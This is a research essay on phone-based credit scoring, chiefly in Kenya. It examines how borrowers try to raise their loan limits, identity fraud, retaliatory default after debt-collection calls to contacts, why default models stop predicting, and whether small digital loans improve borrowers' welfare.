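The business owners MicroSave interviewed raised their limits from one loan to the next, while limits rose slowly or hardly at all for young people, casual labourers and the unemployed. Business owners probably have more money passing through their phones, and some borrow every day or every week to restock, so they build a repayment record faster. This could explain their rising limits even if they aren't trying to influence the score, though they might also be better at gaming it.

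If business owners do find it easier to game their scores, this may not hurt lenders much, provided these owners are also more likely to repay. Borrowers with irregular work would then gain the least, even though they may put in just as much effort.

A limit can also rise because the lender changed something. According to MicroSave, lending firms that partnered with Safaricom reported raising limits by up to 250 percent after they began using its customer data. A borrower whose limit jumped then might attribute the increase to whatever they had been doing that month.

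Such mistakes can easily spread among borrowers. Suppose a lender raises the limit of everyone who repays three loans and ignores savings. A borrower who saves every week and repays three loans will see her limit go up, and may reasonably tell her friends that saving works. If they also save and repay three loans, their limits will rise too, so interviewing them would only find more people who believe that saving works.

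MicroSave's interviews have further weaknesses as evidence. Its loan records were anonymous, so the researchers could not check borrowers' answers against them. Borrowers who have heard the same marketing message for years may also repeat it as a description of their own behaviour. All 50 respondents had borrowed digitally, so the sample left out people who were offered a tiny first limit and decided not to borrow. In the product tests, offers of two to five dollars discouraged some first-time applicants.

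The interviews are good evidence that borrowers know lenders reward certain habits and that some change their behaviour as a result. The interviews can't show how many borrowers do so, whether their limits would have risen anyway, or whether the score has become less accurate. A lender could check its formula to see whether saving raises a limit, but it couldn't tell from the formula whether the savers had become better borrowers.

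### What borrowers think the apps track

M-Shwari users have an advantage over people who borrow from apps, because Safaricom has named the broad kinds of behaviour that count. The M-Shwari users who saved more and made more transactions were at least changing behaviour that counts, while many participants in the Nairobi experiment guessed wrongly about hidden rules.

App users know less about what raises a limit. Donovan and Park studied mobile money and lending in Kenya for more than a decade, lived in Nairobi for several years and interviewed 25 borrowers in 2019. *Privacy, Privation, and Person* (Park and Donovan 2024) also draws on conversations from the summer of 2019. One Nairobi borrower told them that lenders were "tracking digital footprints and financial transactions to get a picture of you". Another man, whose cousin had fallen into debt with two lenders, was disturbed that algorithms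 could "tell the kind of person I am". Both thought lenders watched them closely, but in these quotations neither names a habit that they thought would raise a limit.

Donovan and Park argue that Kenyans now have to behave in ways that lenders approve of. They give the example of credit bureaus that let people check their scores by text message, which encourages people to try to improve their scores. Their argument is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the article doesn't describe anyone changing their calls or contacts to influence an app's lending decisions.

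Lenders have occasionally revealed what they look for. Tala's chief executive told a journalist that people were more likely to repay if their phone contacts had both first and last names. Borrowers could easily fake this by typing in surnames, which would not make them any better at repaying a loan. It probably predicted repayment only because the people who did it didn't know that a lender would look at it.

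But tidying a contact list might not raise a borrower's limit. A data scientist in the industry told Donovan and Park that after their early analyses, lenders hardly needed all those variables, because a few signs of wealth, such as airtime spending or iPhone use, were largely enough to predict repayment. This is one anonymous account from 2020. If it is right, the most useful features for these lenders are ones that borrowers can change only by spending money, which limits gaming but also favours people who are already better off.

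### Borrowing to build a limit

Suppose the vegetable seller borrows KSh1,000 from M-Shwari every month for six months. She doesn't need the money, so she leaves it in her wallet and repays it when it's due. At M-Shwari's fee of 7.5 percent per loan, she pays KSh450 in total. At the 15 percent a month that MicroSave lists for Tala, she would pay KSh900.

The lender learns little from this. The borrower had the KSh1,000 all along, so her repayments show only that she could pay the fee and didn't disappear with the money, not that she could spend KSh1,000 on stock and earn it back in time.

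Her borrowing still makes a larger loan less risky for the lender, which has already collected her fees. The same data scientist told Donovan and Park that encouraging people to borrow repeatedly for a higher limit created a kind of collateral, because by the time the lender offered a sum large enough to worry about, the customer had paid enough in fees to protect it from a loss. The seller's KSh450 in fees would cover more than a fifth of a KSh2,000 loan, before the lender's own costs. After 14 loans of KSh1,000, her fees would exceed the amount of one loan. A lender can therefore profit from rewarding frequent borrowing even if it doesn't predict who will repay.

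This can be called a harm even if the seller never defaults. If she would have repaid a KSh2,000 loan anyway, she has paid KSh450 trying to show that she would, without really showing it. The scoring rule imposes this cost on good borrowers, like the social burden in models of strategic classification. She also can't count on recovering the money through cheaper loans later. At one lender that Putman and colleagues studied, a good record did not seem to lead to cheaper loans.

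But a higher limit has some value even when she isn't using it. If her child falls ill and nobody else will lend to her, being able to borrow KSh2,000 within minutes could be worth far more than KSh450. The fees, if she had saved them instead, would not have covered the same bill. An interest-free promotion might even let her raise her limit for free.

The fees probably do most people little harm, at least while the loans are tiny. KSh450 is about three and a half dollars, although that matters more to someone who earns a few dollars a day. The larger limit is likely the greater danger if it leads a borrower to take on debt she can repay only by going without something important.

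It isn't clear how often people borrow only to raise their limits. MicroSave reports that most customers borrowed regularly to raise theirs, but it doesn't separate people who needed the money from those who didn't. CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On* reports that Kenyans in a national phone survey of more than 3,000 people mostly used digital credit for working capital and everyday consumption. Donovan and Park cite a 2019 survey in which 67 percent of people who borrowed from financial technology firms did so for basic consumption and 20 percent for an emergency.

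Most loans therefore seem to meet an immediate need, but the two motives can overlap. A trader who needs KSh3,000 for stock but qualifies for only KSh500 may take the smaller loan to qualify for the larger one later. Such borrowing is hard to avoid when limits rise in steps.

### Stolen limits and false identities

A limit that a borrower has spent months building is also valuable to thieves. Commsrisk's *10 Arrested In Kenya's Capital of Mobile Money SIM Swap Crime* reports that police arrested ten people in a December raid in Bomet County. They found 11 apparently stolen identity cards, as well as exercise books full of phone numbers and each person's borrowing limit. The suspects allegedly took control of victims' phone numbers, emptied their mobile wallets and borrowed in their names.

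These allegations come from a single raid and don't show how much lenders lose to such thefts. But if the thieves used the notebooks as police suspect, they were interested in borrowers' limits, and a borrower who had repaid carefully to earn a higher limit had also become a more valuable target.

All the lenders MicroSave consulted considered identity fraud a serious problem. They approve loans quickly, and strangers can often obtain the personal details that an application requires. Some fraudsters build a good record under a stolen identity to get a higher limit, with no intention of repaying the final loan. The victim may not find out until a credit bureau lists them as a defaulter. The lender then trains its model on data that wrongly records the victim as having defaulted.

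Lending records can't easily show how common this is. MicroSave found that about a quarter of repeat borrowers had taken two loans within 30 days. Its summary calls this pattern "a definite indicator of identity fraud", but elsewhere the same report attributes it to small limits and short repayment periods, which lead people to borrow again soon. Someone who repays early to raise a limit and then takes the next loan would also fit the pattern. Treating everyone who fits it as a suspected fraudster would penalize some customers for following the lender's own advice.

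### Defaulting out of anger

Borrowers can also refuse to pay. The Kenyan app OKash became notorious for calling people in a defaulter's phone contacts, including parents and bosses. Park and Donovan heard that some borrowers saved the collectors' numbers under names such as "Devil" or "Do Not Pick Up". A young man in Nairobi named Valentine thought the calls were offensive and probably useless, because he would never get involved in a friend's debts. His guess is reasonable, but interviews can't establish whether such calls make people more or less likely to repay.

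In *Angry Borrowers*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect at a large Chinese lender that made small, short-term loans. For the first three days after a payment was due, the lender warned the borrower that it would contact people close to them. On the fourth day, its collectors began calling family, friends and colleagues identified from the borrower's phone account.

The collectors had more work than they could finish, so they reached the contacts of only about 75 percent of late borrowers. Each day the lender ranked these borrowers by how likely they were to repay, and each collector worked down the list from the most likely. Borrowers ranked just above the point where a collector stopped for the day should have been much like those just below it. Liao and colleagues used this similarity to separate the effect of the calls from differences between borrowers.

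Their data did not show which collector made each call, so they couldn't identify the exact stopping points. Instead, they compared borrowers whose contacts received calls late in the day with those whose contacts the lender never reached. They found that calls after 4 pm raised the default rate by 5.9 percentage points. Using only calls after 10 pm left fewer borrowers but made the two groups more alike, and the increase grew to 14.3 points. These are increases of roughly 10 to 25 percent in the default rate among people who were already late. A separate method, which matched borrowers with similar records, gave an increase of 11.6 points.

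The ranking makes these results more convincing because collectors began with the people most likely to repay, so any remaining difference between the groups should have made the calls look more effective than they were. However, the comparison group also included borrowers whose contacts didn't answer, and those borrowers may have differed in ways the records don't capture.

Liao and colleagues conclude that some borrowers defaulted to punish the lender. The effect was concentrated among men and was stronger among people with better credit, who could more easily do without this lender. It was about twice as large for loans made between October 2015 and August 2016, when few borrowers would have expected such calls, and statistically insignificant for later loans.

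Another explanation is that the calls removed a reason to repay, since borrowers who pay to keep a debt secret have less to gain once other people know about it. But Liao and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that women value privacy more than men do, so the effect should be larger among women if this explanation is right. They also considered whether friends and relatives became less willing to help with money. If so, the borrowers should have cut their spending, but their purchases on the shopping site Taobao fell no further than those of other late borrowers.

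The evidence therefore favours retaliation, although it is not direct evidence of anyone's motives. It also does not show that shaming loses lenders money overall, because other studies have found that the threat of exposure makes people less likely to fall behind. The Chinese result does not transfer easily to Kenya, because the effect disappeared once borrowers could expect the calls, and Kenyans have known about them for years.

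When retaliation does occur, it distorts the data lenders use to train their models. The lender may have judged the borrower's finances and phone use correctly, and the borrower might have repaid if the collector had called nobody. A model trained on the default, with no record of what caused it, would rate similar applicants as bad risks. Since the reaction was strongest among borrowers with better credit, the lender could end up distrusting some of its best customers because of how its collectors had treated them.

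## What lending records show about scores that stop predicting

Some borrowers change their habits to raise their credit limits, but only repayment records can show whether this makes scores less accurate. If proxy collapse occurred, people with the same value of a feature would repay less often after the lender started using it than before. This comparison is informative only if the economy, the mix of applicants and the amount of fraud stayed the same, which is rare.

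### Four explanations for one default rate

Suppose a lender's records show that 8 percent of borrowers who save every week default, compared with 16 percent of other borrowers. The lender adds weekly saving to its score, and a year later 12 percent of weekly savers default. Any one of the four changes in the table would produce this rise.

| What happened | Savers with loans | Defaults | Default rate |
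|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lender used savings | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Gaming: 1,000 more people save only to raise their limits, and 16% of them default | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Looser lending: the lender approves 500 savers it used to refuse, and 20% of them default | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| Fraud: 45 thieves save under stolen identities and repay nothing | 1,045 | 125 | 12% |
| Hardship: a slump makes the original savers half as likely again to default | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

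Using savings in the score can itself change who gets loans. Once savings raise the score, some savers with otherwise weak records pass the cut-off for the first time. Saving then looks like a worse predictor, even though no borrower has changed their behavior.

A lender with good records could tell whether a score stopped predicting because of a slump, looser lending, theft or gaming. A slump would probably raise defaults among non-savers too. To check for looser lending, the lender could leave out everyone its old rule would have refused and see whether the score still fails to predict. Thieves are more likely than other borrowers to make no payments at all. Gaming should do the most damage to features that are easy to change, and only after borrowers learn that those features count. If borrowers are gaming the score, their savings should also tend to disappear once their credit limit has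 risen. All these checks require records on individual applicants from before and after the change, which published default rates do not contain.

### How well the scores predicted at first

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested phone-based scoring before it was common. They studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who had moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. To learn who would pay, the company offered the switch to people with all kinds of credit records, and 11 percent defaulted. The researchers used calls and texts made before the switch to compute about 5,500 features, such as whether a person's phone use was growing and how regularly it repeated.

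The table gives each model's accuracy on the ranking measure from the Monedo study, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Tested on the same period | Tested on later customers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone records, random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, regression comparing customers within the same week | 0.63 | 0.59 |
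| Phone records, random forest comparing customers within the same week | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Credit-bureau records | 0.51–0.57 | 0.55–0.58 |

The two best phone models lost much of their accuracy on later customers. The company was not yet using phone records to score anyone, so gaming cannot explain the drop. Björkegren and Grissen suggest that these models had partly learned about events that affected everyone in particular weeks, so they also built versions that compared customers only within the same week. The later test is also rough, since it used shorter phone histories and covered a single period. Still, a lender that launched the logistic model and saw its accuracy fall from 0.76 to 0.60 could easily have blamed gaming for a decline that would have happened without it.

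Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Credit-bureau scores were available for 254,819 of them. The researchers predicted default from ten facts that almost any website can record, including the visitor's device and email provider. This "digital footprint" had an AUC, which measures how well a score separates defaulters from other customers, of 0.696, against 0.683 for the bureau score and 0.736 for the two together. Customers whose email address contained their name were 30 percent less likely to default.

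The shop was already using the footprint to decide who could pay later, so these figures do not strictly predate its use. But someone buying a sofa was unlikely to guess that their email address mattered, and had little to gain from changing it. Default rates fell after the shop introduced the footprint. Customers with a good footprint but a low bureau score also gained access to credit. That kind of change in the pool of borrowers can later make a feature look less predictive even if nobody games it. Berg and colleagues raise Lucas's objection that people might behave differently if lenders used footprints widely. Some changes would be easier than others, since a new email address is free but switching to an iPhone is expensive.

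Kenyan lenders appear to work with similar accuracy. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among Nairobi's credit scorers in 2025. A data scientist at a large bank told the researchers what scores he expected from models. Converted to the scale used here, a decent model for new applicants scores 0.65 and a good one for existing customers scores 0.8.

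### The mortgage model that stopped working

The clearest documented failure of a credit model comes from US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, using the borrower's FICO score (the standard US credit score), the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate and other terms. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For loans issued in 2004, the model predicted that about 6 percent would default, but 13.9 percent did.

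The main change they identified was in the lenders' behaviour. In the first period, lenders securitized (sold on to investors) about 35 percent of subprime loans. From 2001, they securitized about 70 percent. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out things that forms don't record, such as whether the applicant is likely to lose her job. Investors will not pay for such information because they cannot verify it, so a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to collect it.

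Suppose two people with a FICO score of 600 apply for loans, and one of them is about to lose her job. In 1998 a loan officer might have discovered this and turned her down. In 2005 both would get loans. The default rate among borrowers with a score of 600 therefore rises, although neither applicant has tried to influence the score. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this would look like proxy collapse, but the case fails the test for proxy collapse because the pool of borrowers has changed.

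Several of the study's results support this explanation. FICO scores and relative loan size explained only 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but almost 50 percent in 2006, as if lenders had stopped using the other information they had. The model's errors were largest for people with low scores and large loans, the cases where a loan officer's private knowledge should matter most. From 2003, errors were also larger for loans with little documentation of income and assets than for fully documented ones, although both kinds were concentrated in much the same neighbourhoods. When the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was close to zero.

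A later version of the paper, Seru, Rajan and Vig's *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

Falling house prices also contributed. The table shows how many percentage points too low the predictions were for the last two years of loans. The second column gives results for a model refitted each year on all earlier loans. The third gives results for the same model when it also has the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known at the time.

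| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Retraining helped a great deal but did not remove the error, and knowing house prices in advance still left about half of what remained.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitization is the explanation. They fitted a model to each year's loans, using millions of mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016, and tested it on loans from the other years. Private securitization almost vanished after 2008, but the models still predicted poorly. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 home-purchase loans by 42 percent, even when it was given the actual later house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment. More flexible machine-learning models typically did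 worse.

Their results also show that a feature can lose nearly all its effect without anyone having to game it. Among home purchases in 2007, borrowing more than 99 percent of the value of the house raised the risk of default by about 18 percentage points, compared with borrowing less than 60 percent. In 2016, it raised the risk by 0.9 points. A borrower with no stake in the house is in trouble if its price falls, but can often sell and clear the debt if the price rises.

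Kiefer and Mayock show that a failed forecast is weak evidence for any particular cause, since default models fail whenever conditions change enough. Their argument is weaker against the comparison between documented and undocumented loans. A slump should hurt both groups, yet Rajan and colleagues found a larger error for undocumented loans even after allowing for house prices. Changing conditions probably explain part of the failure, but not all of it.

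### Raising a score before borrowing

Americans can raise their credit scores without becoming safer borrowers. For example, someone can pay a stranger with a long, clean credit-card record to add them as an authorised user, so that the account's history appears on their own file. This is gaming in the strict sense, whereas services that add phone and utility bills to a person's file may just reveal a good habit that the score hadn't reflected.

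Rajan and colleagues considered whether such manipulation could explain the mortgage failures. If borrowers had boosted their scores just before applying, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards, so the researchers checked a second dataset that tracked borrowers after they got their loans. High scores were more likely than low ones to fall within six months or a year, but the model's errors were concentrated among borrowers with low scores. Borrowers with little documentation were no more likely to see a fall than those with full documentation.

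The test has limits, because a boost could last longer than a year and a score can also fall when the borrower takes on a large new debt. But it checks for an effect that gaming should have, which few studies of lending records do, and the pattern it found did not fit gaming as the explanation for the failures.

A score can also mislead lenders when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Di Maggio and Yao (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, used records from a US credit bureau to follow people who took personal loans from online lenders. Many appeared to pay off credit cards with part of the money, and their scores rose at first. Then they borrowed more, and after about three months their scores began to fall steadily. Their chance of default over 15 months was 1.1 percentage points higher than that of similar people who borrowed from traditional lenders in the same area and month, a large gap given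 that the average default rate was 1.4 percent.

Moving debt from a card to a loan can raise a borrower's credit score without reducing what they owe, and other lenders may still respond to the higher score. Di Maggio and Yao describe a 2019 study of one online lending platform by Chava, Paradkar and Zhang, which found that card companies raised borrowers' limits because their scores had improved. Among subprime borrowers, the higher limits eventually led to more defaults. The temporary rise in these borrowers' scores gave a wrong prediction and also helped cause the defaults by bringing them extra credit.

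### Recent studies of drift

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) examined drift at LendingClub, a US online lender. The default rate rose from 15.6 percent for loans issued in 2013 to 23.3 percent for loans issued in 2016. A model fitted to the 2013 loans underestimated the later risk, but it still ranked the 2016 borrowers about as well as it had ranked earlier ones. A new model fitted to the 2016 loans ranked them hardly any better. Adding the same constant to every borrower's score corrected most of the underestimate.

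A general rise in risk could produce that pattern, but so could gaming that is equally easy for every applicant. Stable rankings are therefore evidence against the uneven gaming that makes scores less accurate, but they do not show that borrowers kept the same habits. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the available data are not enough to identify the cause.

They also altered some of the recorded outcomes to test how much drift their method could detect. It detected only the larger changes, so it could have missed a slow loss of accuracy from gaming.

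Some loss of accuracy is normal. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports that three default models all did somewhat worse on later borrowers, as expected, but the better models kept their lead over the standard one. In *Fintech Innovations in Banking*, Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025) cite another of their studies, in which newer scoring tools that use data left out of traditional credit scores continued to predict better than traditional measures through the COVID-19 downturn. This shows that the newer tools remained useful, but both kinds of score could have become less accurate during that period.

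### What Kenya's default figures can show

MicroSave analysed Kenyan credit-bureau data from 14 lenders for 2016 to 2018, when phone lending was spreading fast. It found 2.2 million people with non-performing digital loans, meaning loans unpaid for more than 90 days. About 16 percent of digital loans were non-performing, compared with 5 percent of traditional ones.

Digital loans could have a higher default rate even if borrowers had not gamed the scores, because digital lenders accept people whom banks would refuse, give them little time to repay and often know little about them at first. To test for proxy collapse, one would have to compare default rates among digital borrowers who had the same features in different years.

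Forty-nine percent of people with non-performing digital loans owed less than $10. Someone who repaid small loans to raise their limit, planning to disappear with a bigger one, would usually wait for a large limit, so most of these people probably didn't default that way. Some may have been too poor to repay, and others may have been thieves using a stolen identity to take out a first loan. Clearing a bad credit-bureau record also required a visit to the bureau and a fee of about $22, so people who owed less than $10 had little reason to settle the debt later.

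MicroSave also reports that non-performing loans fell by 15 percent over two years. A change in the mix of borrowers could explain this drop without any improvement in the scores. Suppose 25 percent of first-time borrowers and 5 percent of repeat borrowers default. If the share of loans going to first-time borrowers falls from half to a third, the overall default rate drops from 15 to 11.7 percent, even if the score is no better at predicting who will default within either group.

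New borrowers default more often than repeat borrowers. A bank product manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that 20 to 30 percent of first-time borrowers in Kenya's mass market default, while those who repay once tend to keep repaying. An engineer at a phone company estimated the industry-wide repayment rate for mobile loans at around 60 percent. The two figures may not conflict, since the first covers only first loans from lenders that use a scorecard, and people in the industry do not always define default the same way.

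The product manager was also frustrated that lenders using scorecards with excellent ranking statistics still saw default rates of 15 percent or more. A scorecard can rank borrowers by risk almost correctly while many of them default, either because the lender sets a low cut-off or because the whole market is risky. High default rates therefore do not show that the scorecards had decayed.

Mwesigwa and colleagues found a lender that believed borrowers were gaming its scores. A data scientist at a large Nairobi bank said customers had worked out that using their accounts more would raise their limits. This made the measure "subject to manipulation", so the bank restricted how much account use could raise a limit. His statement is the most direct evidence from a Kenyan lender, but he gave no figures to show that account use had become a worse predictor of repayment.

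A feature can also be a bad predictor from the start. The first model at a Nairobi startup that the researchers call Moonshot relied mainly on how much money had passed through a person's accounts in the past six months. One of its developers recalled that only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. He thought people with a lot of money moving through their accounts did not mind the small late fees, and that they borrowed from five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first. Borrowers had had no chance to learn what this first model rewarded. A lender that had skipped this trial and found the same pattern a year after launch might have concluded that borrowers were gaming the model.

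Scores also become less accurate, without hardship, gaming or fraud, when a lender combines the records of two people who have had the same phone number. Phone companies reassign numbers that have been inactive for long enough, so the new owner of a number can inherit a stranger's default. One engineer described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had used digital loans.

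### The Hustler Fund

Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund in November 2022 to lend small sums by phone to people other lenders excluded. Its personal loans last 14 days and cost 8 percent a year, far less than most digital credit. Since February 2023, the Fund has sorted borrowers into nine grades by how well they repay. According to TechTrendsKE's *KCB's Mobile Lending Surge Traces Back to a Simple Source*, the Fund has enrolled 27.42 million people and made KSh71.84 billion in personal loans, an average of about KSh2,600 per person enrolled. More than half of borrowers have paid late or defaulted at some point.

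Borrowers had defaulted on KSh12 billion by 5 March 2026, according to *Mobile money loans dominate Kenya's credit market as fraud bites* (Naliaka, 2026). The government cut the Fund's budget from KSh5 billion to KSh300 million in the 2025/26 financial year.

The KSh12 billion in default is about 17 percent of all the personal loans the Fund has made, but Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a civil rights group's estimate of a 68.3 percent default rate. The higher figure is probably a share of the loans still outstanding. When a borrower repays KSh1,000 and borrows it again, total lending grows by KSh1,000 but the amount outstanding stays the same, while unpaid loans remain on the books. The 17 percent figure therefore makes the Fund look healthier, partly because reliable customers borrow many times.

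Even if the default rate were agreed, it would be hard to say why borrowers did not repay. The Fund deliberately lent to people whom existing scores excluded. An engineer familiar with the project told Mwesigwa and colleagues that its designers had left out betting and account turnover, which other lenders treated as important signs of risk. The president also announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. The Fund thus introduced poorer borrowers, a weaker score and milder penalties together, and each would be expected to raise defaults. Some people may also have seen the money as a political gift.

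Following the same people across lenders would help separate some of these explanations. A borrower who repays a private app but not the Fund in the same month probably has some money and has decided which debt matters more, while one who stops paying both is more likely to be in difficulty. Neither pattern would show whether the borrower had gamed a score. That would require a record of their habits before and after they learned what raised it.

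The Fund's repayment records already influence other lending. KCB, which built the Fund's scoring model, says access to the data helped increase the bank's own mobile lending by 30 percent in 2025. However, the records come from loans whose defaults would not reach the credit bureaus. Many people who ignored a KSh500 debt to the Fund might repay a bank that would report them, and a model trained on the Fund's data without allowing for this would rate them as worse risks than they are. People who repaid the Fund under so little pressure are probably very good risks.

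## Whether loans that are repaid leave borrowers better off

Even if nobody games a credit score and it predicts repayment perfectly, it doesn't measure whether the lender's loans helped borrowers. To find that out, the lender needs measures of hardship and welfare that loan records don't contain.

### Measuring over-indebtedness

Borrowers are over-indebted when their debts force them to make serious sacrifices, borrow more or default. The table applies four common survey measures of over-indebtedness to four invented borrowers.

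| Borrower | Missed a payment | Owes more than half a month's income | Borrowed to repay | Cut food or school fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner who skips lunch for two weeks to repay KSh1,000 on time | No | No | No | Yes |
| A driver who keeps moving a KSh2,000 debt from app to app | No | No | Yes | No |
| A trader who owes KSh30,000 for stock she will sell this week | No | Yes | No | No |
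| A student who forgets to repay KSh300 | Yes | No | No | No |

The cleaner and the driver have the clearest debt problems, but a survey that counted only missed payments or large debts would identify the student and the trader instead.

Default rates can differ greatly depending on whether they count loans or borrowers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, studied new customers of a Nigerian app lender over about three months. They found that 7 percent of loans ended in default, but 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once, because most took several loans.

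Cutting back on food and school fees comes closest to what people mean by over-indebtedness, but poor households do this with or without a digital loan. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) surveyed Kenyan households on both sides of M-Shwari's approval cut-off. Nearly 90 percent had suffered an illness, a job loss or some other setback in the previous six months, and 41 percent had missed a meal as a result. That share was almost identical among customers who had initially qualified for a loan and those who had not. Researchers who interviewed only borrowers could easily blame the loans for hardship that the borrowers would have suffered anyway.

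### What Kenyan borrowers report

How common repayment problems appear depends heavily on the measure used. In the Competition Authority's inquiry, Putman and colleagues surveyed 793 users of digital financial services by phone, 430 of whom had taken a digital loan. Of these borrowers, 77 percent said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once. That figure covers a borrower's whole history and includes people who paid a few days late, so it should be far higher than the share of loans in default at any one time.

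Most borrowers with several mobile loans open at once gave reasons that don't imply trouble with an earlier debt. Fifty-two percent cited an emergency, and 35 percent said their loan limits were too small. Twelve percent took a second loan when they had not repaid the first, 7 percent borrowed to repay another mobile loan, and 4 percent borrowed to repay some other kind of loan. If those shares apply to the 44 percent of borrowers who had several loans open after the March 2020 shutdown, about 5 percent of all borrowers borrowed to repay another loan. Estimates of debt distress from the same survey could thus range from 5 to 77 percent.

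Putman and colleagues linked the accounts of four lenders and found that only 6 percent of borrowers had accounts with more than one of them. This almost certainly understates how many people borrow from several lenders, because the records did not include loans from any other lender. At one of the four, an app lender, 65 percent of borrowers had also borrowed from at least one of the other three.

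The World Bank's 2025 Findex survey covers the whole adult population, but it measures borrowing better than distress. Using the survey, Carboni reports that 86 percent of Kenyans who took a formal loan in 2024 borrowed from a mobile-money provider. Still, more Kenyans borrowed informally than formally. A household's phone loans may therefore be a small part of its debt, and a lender that sees only those loans can't tell whether the household can afford another.

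### The M-Shwari cut-off

To find out whether loans cause hardship or relieve it, researchers need to know what would have happened to borrowers without the loans. M-Shwari's approval rule lets them estimate this. The bank scores customers when they open an account and gives a credit limit of zero to anyone below a cut-off. Customers never see their scores, so those just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, and a sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the loans.

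Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 6,000 people who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. They reached 4,136 of them at least 18 months later. Among people just below the cut-off, 46 percent had a loan of some kind, and the share was 10.6 percentage points higher among those just above it. M-Shwari loans had not replaced other loans, so they had added to people's borrowing.

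Among households that had suffered a setback, about 68 percent of the comparison group had cut spending because of it, and those just above the cut-off were 6.3 percentage points less likely to have done so. The protection seemed strongest after an illness or a death in the household. Eligible households were also somewhat more likely to spend on education, but the researchers found no effect on total consumption, savings or assets.

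The finding about setbacks is encouraging but imprecise. Its standard error is 3.0 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to about 12 points. Overall, the two groups cut spending at nearly the same rate, 63.3 percent above the cut-off and 62.8 percent below it. The estimated benefit therefore depends on the trend lines the researchers fitted on each side, although it changed little when they used a narrower range of scores.

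The effect also looks large for such small loans, which averaged about $4.80. Bank records show that eligibility raised the share of people who had ever taken an M-Shwari loan by 24 percentage points. If all the benefit went to those extra borrowers, they would have become about 26 percentage points less likely to cut spending. Either a few dollars at the right moment help a lot, or the true effect is towards the lower end of the range. Some people may also have benefited from knowing they could borrow, whether or not they did.

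### Random approvals in Nigeria

The Nigerian study used a randomized trial instead. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender enrolled 46,937 new applicants. It approved a random half regardless of credit score, unless they triggered a fraud warning, and applied its usual credit-score cut-off to the rest. It also randomly varied the size of the first loan offer between about $3 and $36. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 1,618 of the applicants about three months after they applied.

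Automatic approval increased borrowing by about $30 in total for people the lender would normally have refused. Loans cost 15 to 22 percent a month. These people's subjective well-being, an index of life satisfaction and symptoms of depression, rose by 0.281 standard deviations, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms. Their income, spending, savings and ability to cope with setbacks did not change significantly. Offering people larger first loans had little effect on their well-being.

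The people who benefited had credit scores that marked them as bad risks. The gains also appeared larger for people with low scores and for the unemployed, although these differences were generally not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a lender that ranks applicants by their chance of repaying may be refusing some of the people a loan would help most.

But when the survey took place, borrowers had yet to repay 46 percent of the credit they had received, so many had benefited from the money before feeling the full cost of repaying it. The final analysis included only about 3 percent of the people in the trial, because most never answered the text message inviting them to take part. The researchers reweighted the sample to allow for slightly different response rates in the two groups, but reweighting can't correct for people who didn't respond because their loans had gone badly.

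The size of the effect is another reason for caution. It is more than twice the average effect of cash-transfer programmes on mental health, although those programmes gave people far more money and did not require repayment. The Nigerian lender charged no late fees and penalised default only by refusing further loans. The same loan could do more harm in Kenya, where borrowers who default may face late fees, a listing at a credit bureau and calls to relatives.

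Evidence from Malawi is broadly similar. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson also used an approval cut-off to study loans that averaged about $4 and cost 10 percent a month. According to a summary by Björkegren and colleagues, there was some evidence that borrowers felt better about their finances.

Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied a Mexican digital lender and found that borrowers were about a fifth less likely to default when the lender took 20 hours instead of 10 to deliver the money. The study measured repayment, not welfare, but it suggests that fast delivery, which makes these loans useful in an emergency, also leads some people to take loans they can't repay.

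### Phone data as a measure of welfare

The most favourable results come from Kenya. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a large app lender that randomly approved some applications its model would have rejected. It compares 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 rejected applicants with similar scores who had applied at around the same time. Each person's follow-up ran from the first application in the study to the last, between April 2018 and January 2022.

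Relative to the comparison group, approved borrowers' monthly income rose by 20.8 percent and they became 23.5 percent more likely to have work. Their phones also held 26.8 percent more text messages and recorded visits to 9.4 percent more cities. Chen and colleagues treat these phone records as signs of greater prosperity, citing earlier research that links such data to wealth.

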